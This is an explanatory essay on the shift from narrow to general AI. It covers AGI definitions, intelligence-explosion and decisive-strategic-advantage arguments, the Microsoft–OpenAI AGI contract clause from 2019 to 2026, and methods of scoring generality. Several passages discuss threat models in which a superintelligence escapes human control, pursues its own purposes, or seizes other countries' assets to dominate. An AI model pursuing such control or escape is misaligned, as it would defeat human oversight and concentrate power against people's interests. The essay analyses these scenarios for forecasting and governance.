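# From narrow AI to general AI: how forecasts and risk analyses treat the transition

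## Narrow AI, general AI and why risk analysts separate them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that people use their minds to do, such as recognising speech, planning a route or proving a theorem. Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that biologists rely on to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is narrow because it cannot do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Many forecasts and risk analyses treat the transition from narrow to general AI as the point where the stakes change, because a machine that could do most human work might upset economies, military balances and the distribution of power in ways that a better protein predictor would not.

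### The terms

Writers use "AGI" for several related ideas. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organisation RAND, list eight definitions. They adopt one close to OpenAI's, which defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work, in many different fields, at least as well as people. One could test this by giving the same system a set of accounts, a legal brief and a software fault, and comparing the results with those of people who do such work for a living. People still disagree about how many kinds of work make up "most".

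Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom (2016) coined the term for a questionnaire, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, that set a lower bar: machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They wanted a term that wasn't associated with any camp, but their definition caused some confusion. One expert replied that he or she couldn't say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions in which most people work. The stricter definition includes physical work, so a machine that could do every desk job but could not nurse a patient or mend a pipe would pass a purely cognitive test for AGI but would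 not count as HLMI.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, such as from 3 to 30 per cent a year for the world economy. A fairly narrow system that designed new energy technologies could in principle qualify, while an AGI that its makers kept in a laboratory might not have such an effect for years.

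Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system would be as far ahead of the best physicist, lawyer or general as a chess program is ahead of a grandmaster. *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), a study by a network of futurists called The Millennium Project, uses the term differently. In that study, an AGI becomes a superintelligence once it has escaped human understanding and control and pursues purposes of its own. This makes loss of control part of the definition, while other writers treat it as an open question because a superintelligence in the usual sense could remain obedient.

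### Generality and performance

Most of these definitions combine two separate measurements: generality, the number and variety of tasks a system can do, and performance, how well it does each. A chess program such as Stockfish plays far better than any world champion but can do nothing else. A ten-year-old child plays chess poorly but can make a sandwich, follow a story, comfort a friend and learn a new game from a short explanation. Making Stockfish stronger raises its performance but not its generality, so no amount of such progress would produce AGI. Computers have beaten world chess champions since 1997 without shifting the balance of power between states. One definition that Sarma and colleagues describe includes both measurements by requiring the "versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, and some researchers have tried to turn it into a numerical score.

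Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit neither category neatly. One model can write software, translate a contract and explain a blood test, but its abilities may be jagged, meaning exceptional in some domains and weak in others. If they stay that way, the transition may have no clear date, because a model could outperform specialists in several fields while still failing at something most adults can do. Autonomy may also lag, so a system could excel in enough domains to count as AGI on an economic definition without being able to form and pursue its own goals, the ability behind many safety concerns.

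### How the distinction entered thinking about risk

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of a threshold in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The machine would be the last invention people need make, but only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993) quotes this condition along with the rest of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good also thought such a machine more likely than not before the year 2000.

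Good defines his machine as general, but his conclusion depends only on its skill at designing AI. A system that was superb at designing AI and mediocre at everything else would start the same chain of better successors. The argument also doesn't establish how fast this would happen, because a machine might take a week or twenty years to design a better successor.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in an argument about war three decades later. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, wrote mainly about molecular manufacturing, in which self-copying machines would assemble products from the molecular scale up, but he argued that advanced AI could bring most of the same dangers without it. By AGI he meant systems, conscious or not, that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in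 almost any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle.

Gubrud argued that people limit war because they tire, make mistakes, go home to rest and sometimes refuse to fight. Earlier automation did not remove these limits because it never supplied "a general replacement for the human brain". Once computers did, a state could have factories and forces that run themselves and obey without delay or resistance. It could also copy its trained machines at will, while a human expert takes some twenty years to educate. Even so, Gubrud doubted that any nation would gain a decisive lead in these technologies, because an advantage of even a few years would be very expensive, nuclear arsenals would continue to deter attack for a long time, and rivals would hurry to catch up. He thought the danger lay in the fear of such a lead, which was the most compelling reason to expect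 an arms race.

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long exchange of blog posts whether a single project, and not only a state, could outrun everyone else. The posts, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), open with Hanson's thought experiment about a company called UberTool, whose tools each help to improve the others. UberTool sells almost nothing, puts every improvement back into its own toolmaking, and emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson then pointed to a real team with a similar plan, Douglas Engelbart's group in California, which used its own tools to make better ones. The group showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool takes thousands of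 small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought the comparison overlooked what would be new about AI. Engelbart's tools improved, but the brains of the people using them stayed much as they had been since the first farmers. An AI able to rewrite its own code would improve the system making the improvements, so each gain could speed up the next. Hanson replied that being able to change oneself does not bring the wisdom to do it usefully.

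By their live debate in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky had narrowed their disagreement to whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would dominate a larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson thought they would not, because farming had spread about half through farmers taking territory and half through neighbours copying them, and the first industrial regions had needed the rest of the economy as suppliers and customers. Yudkowsky replied that AI projects borrowed little from one another and resembled species, which do not exchange genes.

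Developments since then support Hanson's view on copying, at least for the period before AI does most of the research. Sarma and colleagues recount that between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four companies released major new models, and each briefly led the rankings until the next overtook it. Nobody knows whether the companies would stay so close if one company's AI began to improve itself as Yudkowsky described.

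In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the feared outcome a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other respects large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The size of the lead needed depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology powerful enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. The United States, for example, did not come to rule the world when it alone had atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949.

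A small project would need a huge rise in productivity to dominate by economic means. With a budget of a billion dollars a year, it would have to become ten thousand times more productive to produce ten trillion dollars' worth of output, roughly a tenth of the world economy. RAND researchers have since proposed an economic version of the concept, in which a lead reinforces itself. A project might need a much smaller rise if it could disable or seize the most important assets, such as other countries' armed forces. An AI could also cause a catastrophe without dominating, for example by wrecking a civilisation in an attack that destroyed the AI too.

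### Why generality might be a threshold

Three claims support the view that risk changes in kind when AI becomes general, and each is open to challenge.

General AI could substitute for people across the whole economy. When a machine takes over weaving or bookkeeping, the workers it displaces can move to tasks it cannot do, but a machine that can do most tasks leaves them few other jobs. Gubrud's argument about soldiers leads to a political version of this claim, that rulers and owners who no longer need workers, officials or troops no longer have to bargain with them. Both claims assume that the machines are cheap and reliable enough to replace people in practice, and that laws and customs allow it.

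General AI could also do AI research, which Good's intelligence explosion depends on. AI systems already help to write code and design experiments, but Sarma and colleagues place the threshold of concern much further along, at the automation of all or nearly all AI research and development. This work requires programming, mathematics and experimental judgement, which AI could master well before it became general in other respects. Scarce chips or slow experiments might then hold research back, however able the researchers.

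General AI would also face situations that nobody had tested. Engineers can run a chess program through millions of positions of the kind it will face, but they cannot do the same for a system that helps to run a business or a ministry, because the possible situations are endless. The Millennium Project defines AGI partly as the ability to address novel problems with novel strategies, and calls for continuous audits. The difference from narrow AI is one of degree, since a self-driving car also encounters roads and accidents that its makers never tested.

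AI that falls short of AGI could still do serious harm in cyberattacks, biological research or mass persuasion. For that reason, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tied extra safety measures to specific dangerous abilities rather than to AGI as such. Generality is therefore a proxy for the things analysts fear, and it is reliable only if broad substitution, automated research and untested behaviour all arrive together.

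### Three stages and three questions

The sentence "AGI has arrived" can describe quite different events, which Sarma and colleagues arrange in three stages:

- **Technical capability:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Deployment:** people use that ability widely, in products or in their work.
- **Societal transformation:** the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

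The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch), and capable AI might help to deploy itself, so electricity is not a reliable guide. Even so, an AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right. The stages also call for different responses. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to capability, because a dangerous ability can matter before many people have it, while labour and education policy can wait until economic effects appear.

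Arguments about risk also involve three separate questions: whether AGI arrives, how fast AI ability grows afterwards (the period forecasters call takeoff), and who gains power from it. Writers often treat these as one question. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the US Marine Corps University, uses AGI and superintelligence as synonyms, which makes AGI's arrival and all later growth a single event. Glenn, in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations, argues that the initial conditions for AGI will determine whether superintelligence evolves to benefit humanity, which assumes that AGI leads to superintelligence.

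In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts when high-level machine intelligence would exist. They then asked respondents to assume that it existed and estimate the chance that machines would go on to greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. Participants in AGI conferences put the thirty-year figure at 90 per cent, while the most-cited authors in AI put it at 50. Only 170 of about 550 people invited replied, and the response rate was highest among the AGI conference participants, so the poll is better evidence of how much opinion varied than of how machine intelligence will grow. Müller and Bostrom also asked whether the long-run effect on humanity would be good or bad, but not who would control the machines.

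Predicting when AGI will arrive and how fast growth will be does not settle how concentrated power will become. Power could stay dispersed despite rapid growth if rivals copied or stole the leading system within weeks, and slow growth could still concentrate it if one government or company controlled the chip supply or kept the best models from everyone else. A company that reserved an AGI for its own research would hold an advantage while outsiders, watching products and employment figures, saw no sign of it.

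## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract, 2019 to 2026

From 2019 to 2026, the arrival of AGI would have had legal consequences under a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft financed OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in exchange for a licence to use and sell its technology. The licence excluded any AGI that OpenAI built, and OpenAI alone would decide what to do with it. The companies rewrote the terms several times as the sums at stake grew, and in April 2026 they stopped tying them to AGI.

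### Why OpenAI wanted the clause

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015, partly because they feared what would happen if one company or person controlled the first AGI. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, a list of exhibits from a lawsuit between two of the founders, includes a September 2017 message in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that OpenAI's goal was partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that the structure under negotiation could leave him with absolute control. The list also includes an August 2018 term sheet in which OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as a donation, because nobody could know the role of money "in a post-AGI world".

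The OpenAI Charter, published in April 2018, supplied the definition of AGI that the later contract relied on. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AGI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It does not specify who decides whether a system meets the definition, or by what test. No payments depended on the definition at the time, so nobody stood to gain money from declaring AGI early or late. The Charter also commits OpenAI to act on a forecast. If a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help, typically once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

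### 2019: a licence for "pre-AGI" technology

By 2019 OpenAI needed far more computing power than donations could buy. It created a subsidiary that could pay investors a return up to a fixed cap, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft could profit from technology developed before AGI, but the non-profit would keep control of AGI itself, which its founders thought too powerful for a single investor.

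Brockman, who wrote the announcement, described AGI differently from the Charter, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person, like a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. A system that did most office and factory work slightly better than people, without ever making a discovery, would meet the Charter's definition but fall well short of Brockman's. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a news item about the 36-page agreement, reports that the contract used the Charter's wording. The agreement stayed private until it became an exhibit in the Musk trial in 2026.

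The board of OpenAI's non-profit had the power to declare AGI. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that the board had six members. The definition listed no tasks and set no pass mark, so the board would have had to decide what counted as "most" work and how much better than people the system had to be. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration, which would free its most valuable system from Microsoft's licence, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. But OpenAI also had a reason to wait, because it depended on Microsoft for money and computers.

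The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the AGI clause in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Emails that GeekWire found in court filings suggest that the executives were thinking about cloud computing instead. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, remarked that OpenAI's profit cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies, and she expected the real money to come from sales of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

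The definition of AGI was soon disputed. In a 2024 complaint against OpenAI, which HackerNoon republished, Musk claimed that the company had already reached AGI and was keeping it for private gain. His evidence included a paper in which Microsoft's own scientists wrote that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The word "incomplete" weakens his claim, as does GPT-4's inability to do most paid work without supervision. But if a court had agreed with him, GPT-4 would have fallen outside Microsoft's licence without any declaration by OpenAI's board.

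### 2023: a test based on profits

When Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a second test, called "sufficient AGI". They did not publish it, and accounts of it come from documents that The Information obtained. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the central condition in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). OpenAI's systems had to be able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

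This is a strange measure of intelligence, but it makes some sense as a way to settle accounts with investors. Under the capped structure, they had no claim on OpenAI's profits beyond a fixed total. If a system could earn that total, OpenAI could pay them everything they were owed, and the non-profit could then keep the technology without cheating anyone.

The board still made the declaration, but Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. Microsoft's share of the profits was $92 billion at the time. OpenAI had to show only that its AI could earn the money, not that it already had. The evidence would therefore have been a business forecast, and each side could have disputed its assumptions about prices, customers and competitors. OpenAI still gained from an early declaration and Microsoft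 from a late one, but Microsoft could now delay the declaration by rejecting the method.

A narrow AI system could pass a profit test for AGI, and a general one could fail it. Suppose OpenAI built a system that could only design medicines, and it produced fifty drugs that each earned $2 billion in profit. The total would be $100 billion, so the system would pass. If OpenAI instead built a system that could do almost any office job as well as a person, but three rivals released equally good ones in the same month, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the machines. At a profit of $1 billion a year, OpenAI would need a century to reach $100 billion, so the system would fail. The result depends on patents and rivals as much as on the system's abilities, and the test would be harder to pass if AGI spread quickly.

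How much Microsoft would have lost is also unclear. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would have access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Other reports describe a complete loss of access. Both accounts could be partly right if passing the profit test ended only Microsoft's exclusive rights.

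### October 2025: an expert panel

By mid-2025 both companies considered AGI plausible, and the clause had become an obstacle. OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit subsidiary into a more ordinary company. Microsoft could block the change because major decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money. GeekWire puts Microsoft's share of the 2019 contributions at 85 per cent. Microsoft used this veto to press OpenAI to drop the clause, but OpenAI refused.

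Each chief executive held the view of AGI that suited his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that AGI was near. According to The Decoder, Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed such talk as hype and "benchmark-hacking", and said the real test would be 10 per cent annual growth in the world economy. Both may have been sincere, but an early AGI would have released OpenAI from its obligations, while the economy might not have met Nadella's test until long after the contract expired. The negotiators also discussed keeping the clause but replacing AGI with superintelligence, a more distant threshold.

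The agreement of 28 October 2025 kept the AGI trigger but reduced what depended on it. OpenAI (2025) set out the new terms:

- **Models and products:** Microsoft kept its rights through 2032, including rights to models developed after AGI.
- **Research methods:** Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential methods, and to models meant only for research or internal use, would last until an expert panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
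- **Exclusivity:** Microsoft's exclusive licence, and Azure's exclusive right to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, would last until AGI.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- **Competition:** Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

OpenAI would still declare when it had achieved AGI, but an independent panel of experts now had to verify the declaration. The technology writer M. G. Siegler thought this was better than leaving the decision to a board with an obvious conflict of interest, as the earlier arrangement had. He also asked who would sit on the panel, and how its members could define AGI when the companies could not. OpenAI did not name the members or describe a test in its announcement. The panel could reject a premature declaration, but the published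 terms gave it no power to act if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it.

The financial incentives remained large. If OpenAI was still paying Microsoft the 20 per cent of revenue that The Decoder had reported, then on revenue of $40 billion a year it would have owed $8 billion for each year without a verified AGI. Microsoft also stood to gain from OpenAI's success, however early it came, because the restructuring gave Microsoft about 27 per cent of the new company, a stake worth some $135 billion.

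On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement the same day that their own terms had not changed, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it. Azure would also host certain requests to OpenAI's models that came through the partnership with Amazon. OpenAI now had more to gain from an early declaration of AGI, because another large partner was ready to sell its technology.

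### April 2026: dates and a cap in place of AGI

Two months later the companies dropped the AGI trigger. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence to its models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". GeekWire, citing The Information, puts the cap at $38 billion. At a 20 per cent share, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion in revenue.

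The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied. In September 2026, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" and confirmed that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to an Axios report quoted by Tech Trenches. The contract no longer requires anyone to declare AGI or provide evidence of it, and a declaration would not change what either company owes the other.

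### AGI as a legal trigger

The companies never used the clause, so no board, panel or court had to apply it to a real system. A single threshold was hard to write into a contract because each proposed test measured something different. The Charter's definition concerns what a system can do, the profit test concerns what it could earn, and Nadella's test of 10 per cent growth concerns the effect it has had on the world economy. These correspond roughly to the stages of capability, deployment and societal transformation, which may be decades apart, so the choice of test could matter more than the pace of research.

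A threshold also works badly when a lot of money depends on one disputed judgement. The law can use an eighteenth birthday as the start of adulthood, even though people disagree about when a child becomes an adult, because neither side in a dispute can change the date. OpenAI and Microsoft could each argue for a definition of AGI that favoured them. The 2026 terms instead rely on dates and a sum of money, which an accountant can check.

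The amendment can be defended as a sensible simplification. OpenAI said it would bring flexibility and certainty, and that greater predictability would help both companies build at scale. A company committing hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres has good reason to want to know what it will owe in 2029. The amendment also removed a financial motive to exaggerate or deny progress, which matters if governments and the public rely on the companies' own statements about their systems' capabilities. It ended Microsoft's exclusive rights immediately, without waiting for AGI.

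The opposing view is that the complications served a purpose. According to The Decoder, OpenAI originally wanted the clause to keep a world-changing technology out of the hands of a single profit-driven company. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring, argued that the company's original form gave it a legally enforceable duty to put the public's interests before those of investors and to restrict private claims on its technology. The clause was one such restriction. Since October 2025 Microsoft has had rights to models built after AGI, and since April 2026 none of the commercial terms that OpenAI has described would end because a model reached a certain level of ability. A non-profit foundation still controls OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) notes, but the foundation can no longer withhold an AGI from Microsoft before 2032 merely by declaring that OpenAI has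 one.

How much protection the public lost depends on how well the clause would have worked. It limited Microsoft's control of AGI but not OpenAI's, and OpenAI would also have been a private company with enormous power if it had kept an AGI to itself. The non-profit's board was supposed to prevent that, but its position proved weak in November 2023. When the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary to hire him and his staff, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Altman was back within five days, and messages described by GeekWire show that Nadella and his colleagues had vetted candidates for the new board. Declaring AGI would have threatened Microsoft's interests far more directly than dismissing Altman did, and Microsoft could have made the same offer to OpenAI's staff.

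## Scoring how general an AI system is

The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI required a yes-or-no answer to whether a system was AGI. Researchers have tried to measure generality by degree instead, so that a system can count as partly general and its remaining gaps can be identified. Google DeepMind published a grid of levels in 2023, and 33 researchers published a percentage score in October 2025. Neither settled the argument that began in September 2026, when the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia suggested that AGI was already here.

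### Google DeepMind's grid

The "Levels of AGI" grid measures performance and generality separately. Its rows are six levels of performance, starting with no AI at level 0. Its two columns separate narrow systems, which handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists the standards for the upper levels. A "competent" general system performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. An "expert" reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a virtuoso in the narrow column. The chatbots of 2024 were in the general column, but only at the first level, "emerging".

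*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) explains that DeepMind modelled the grid on the levels of driving automation, which describe how much of the driving a car can do itself. DeepMind wanted each level to come with measurements, likely risks and changes in how people work with the system. A regulator could then add precautions step by step instead of waiting for a system to cross one disputed threshold.

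"Most tasks" is a loose standard. Suppose an evaluator lists 100 tasks. A system that reaches the 90th percentile on 60 of them and fails completely at the other 40 would count as an expert AGI. A system that reaches the 85th percentile on all 100 would count only as competent, although many employers would prefer it. The result also depends on which tasks the evaluator chooses, and DeepMind did not supply a list.

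The grid also gives breadth only two values. An assistant that could do all the work of a law office but no chemistry would fit neither column well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore proposed a scale with five levels of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) made a smaller change, adding a "broad" column for complex tasks across several domains. Intermediate levels let an evaluator record that a system has grown from one task to several related ones, as DeepMind's game-playing programs did when they went from playing only Go to also playing chess and shogi. However, every extra level adds a boundary that people can dispute.

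Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a general technology changes a society only if it also keeps improving, spreads throughout the economy and leads people to invent other things that work with it.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied a list of tasks. Its standard for AGI is the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult, and its list comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that designs intelligence tests. For more than a century, psychologists have studied which test results go together. If people who are good at one kind of puzzle tend to be good at another, both puzzles probably draw on a common ability. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow, arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory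 in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10 per cent of a score, with 100 per cent meaning AGI. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they left out six physical or sensory abilities that appear in the theory they drew on, including touch and smell. A system could therefore score 100 per cent and still be unable to do physical tasks such as carrying a tray.

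The points for each broad ability are divided among narrower skills. Reasoning has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for working out an unstated rule from feedback. One question about what other people know describes Mary picking up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and walking to the till, then asks whether she is likely to know about the mould. Evaluators mark the answers by hand and can use whatever tests are best at the time, so companies cannot simply train a model on a fixed set of answers. However, two careful evaluators may arrive at different scores.

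| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

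Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points GPT-5 gained. Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories. The tests for this include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and laying out a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week.

Soon afterwards, Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, examined the missing points with Hiscott in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They thought ordinary engineering could recover most of them. On one test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o had scored 43.8 per cent in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent, against a human average of 88.9. Some apparent failures of reasoning were failures to interpret images, since leading models did 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when someone described the pictures in words. Memory was the exception, because developers freeze a model when training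 ends and it cannot then learn from its users. Khoja and Hiscott expected that changing this would take a breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50 per cent chance that a public model would score above 95 per cent overall by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030.

Hendrycks and colleagues had not added a newer model to their website by August 2026, so the best-known AGI score is for a system more than a year old. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected the later GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that let it work as an agent, because such software can save files and return them to the model when it needs them.

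Whether this counts as memory is disputed. *A bad definition of AGI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that evaluators switch off external tools for the memory tests, which makes a score of zero unsurprising. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such tools as workarounds that create a "brittle illusion of general capability". For example, a model can hold a whole set of documents in its working memory, but this takes a lot of computation and breaks down on tasks that take weeks. Their view makes sense for a study of the model itself, but an employer would use the model together with its files, just as a firm relies on an accountant who keeps notes.

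### What an average can hide

Suppose System A scores 100 per cent in nine abilities and 0 in long-term memory storage, while System B scores 80 per cent in all ten. Their averages are 90 and 80 per cent. System A appears closer to AGI, but it would be a poor accountant. It could answer any question about tax law, but every morning it would have forgotten the client, the previous day's decisions and all its manager's corrections. If the evaluator counts only the weakest ability, System A scores 0 and System B scores 80 per cent.

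The scoring rule also affects how much progress AI seems to have made. GPT-5's average is 30 points higher than GPT-4's, but both models score 0 by the weakest-ability rule. If engineers raised GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 30 per cent and changed nothing else, its average would rise only from 57 to 60, while its weakest-ability score would rise from 0 to 30.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights for this reason. Averaging assumes that any ability can make up for any other, so a system that scores 90 per cent on speed earns nine points even if it cannot retain anything it learns. The weakest-ability rule allows no such compensation, which is an equally serious fault. A profoundly deaf person would score close to zero on auditory processing, and therefore overall, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence.

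Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looked for a compromise in a family of averages that mathematicians call generalised means. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the formula is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10]^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and the result approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. Fourati averaged the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gave 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4.

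These figures look more precise than they are. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, and obtained 16 per cent for GPT-5. Replacing each zero with 1 per cent would have given about 39 per cent, and no memory test is precise enough to justify either choice over the other. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total could mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores with it.

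### September 2026 and "the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing. He nevertheless thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies depend on, said that "AGI has arrived".

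Neither man offered a definition or a test. A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Other tests include making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, studying as a robot student and holding down ordinary jobs. The society concluded that Astra's results were evidence for several proposed components of general intelligence, but that nobody had tested the model directly on others. Even for the imitation game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

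Astra's scores were uneven. It solved 97.6 per cent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics, but scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Within days of the claims, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased and more capable model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society cautions against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several.

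The most widely quoted result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and then plan. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it measures how many actions a player takes as well as whether the player finishes. Humans can solve all the games. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7.

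Astra has two scores on the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it remembers between requests:

- **Standard harness (62.7 per cent, $26,098):** every company's model has the same simple interface, and has to decide which notes to write down and carry forward.
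- **Provider adapter (99.9 per cent, $18,817):** the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

Playing under the standard harness is like forgetting everything between turns except what is in your notebook, while the provider adapter lets you keep your train of thought. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when the testers turned its reasoning effort down to none, so continuity mattered more than extra thinking. The same disagreement about memory arises with the ten-ability score, but here it affects the result much more.

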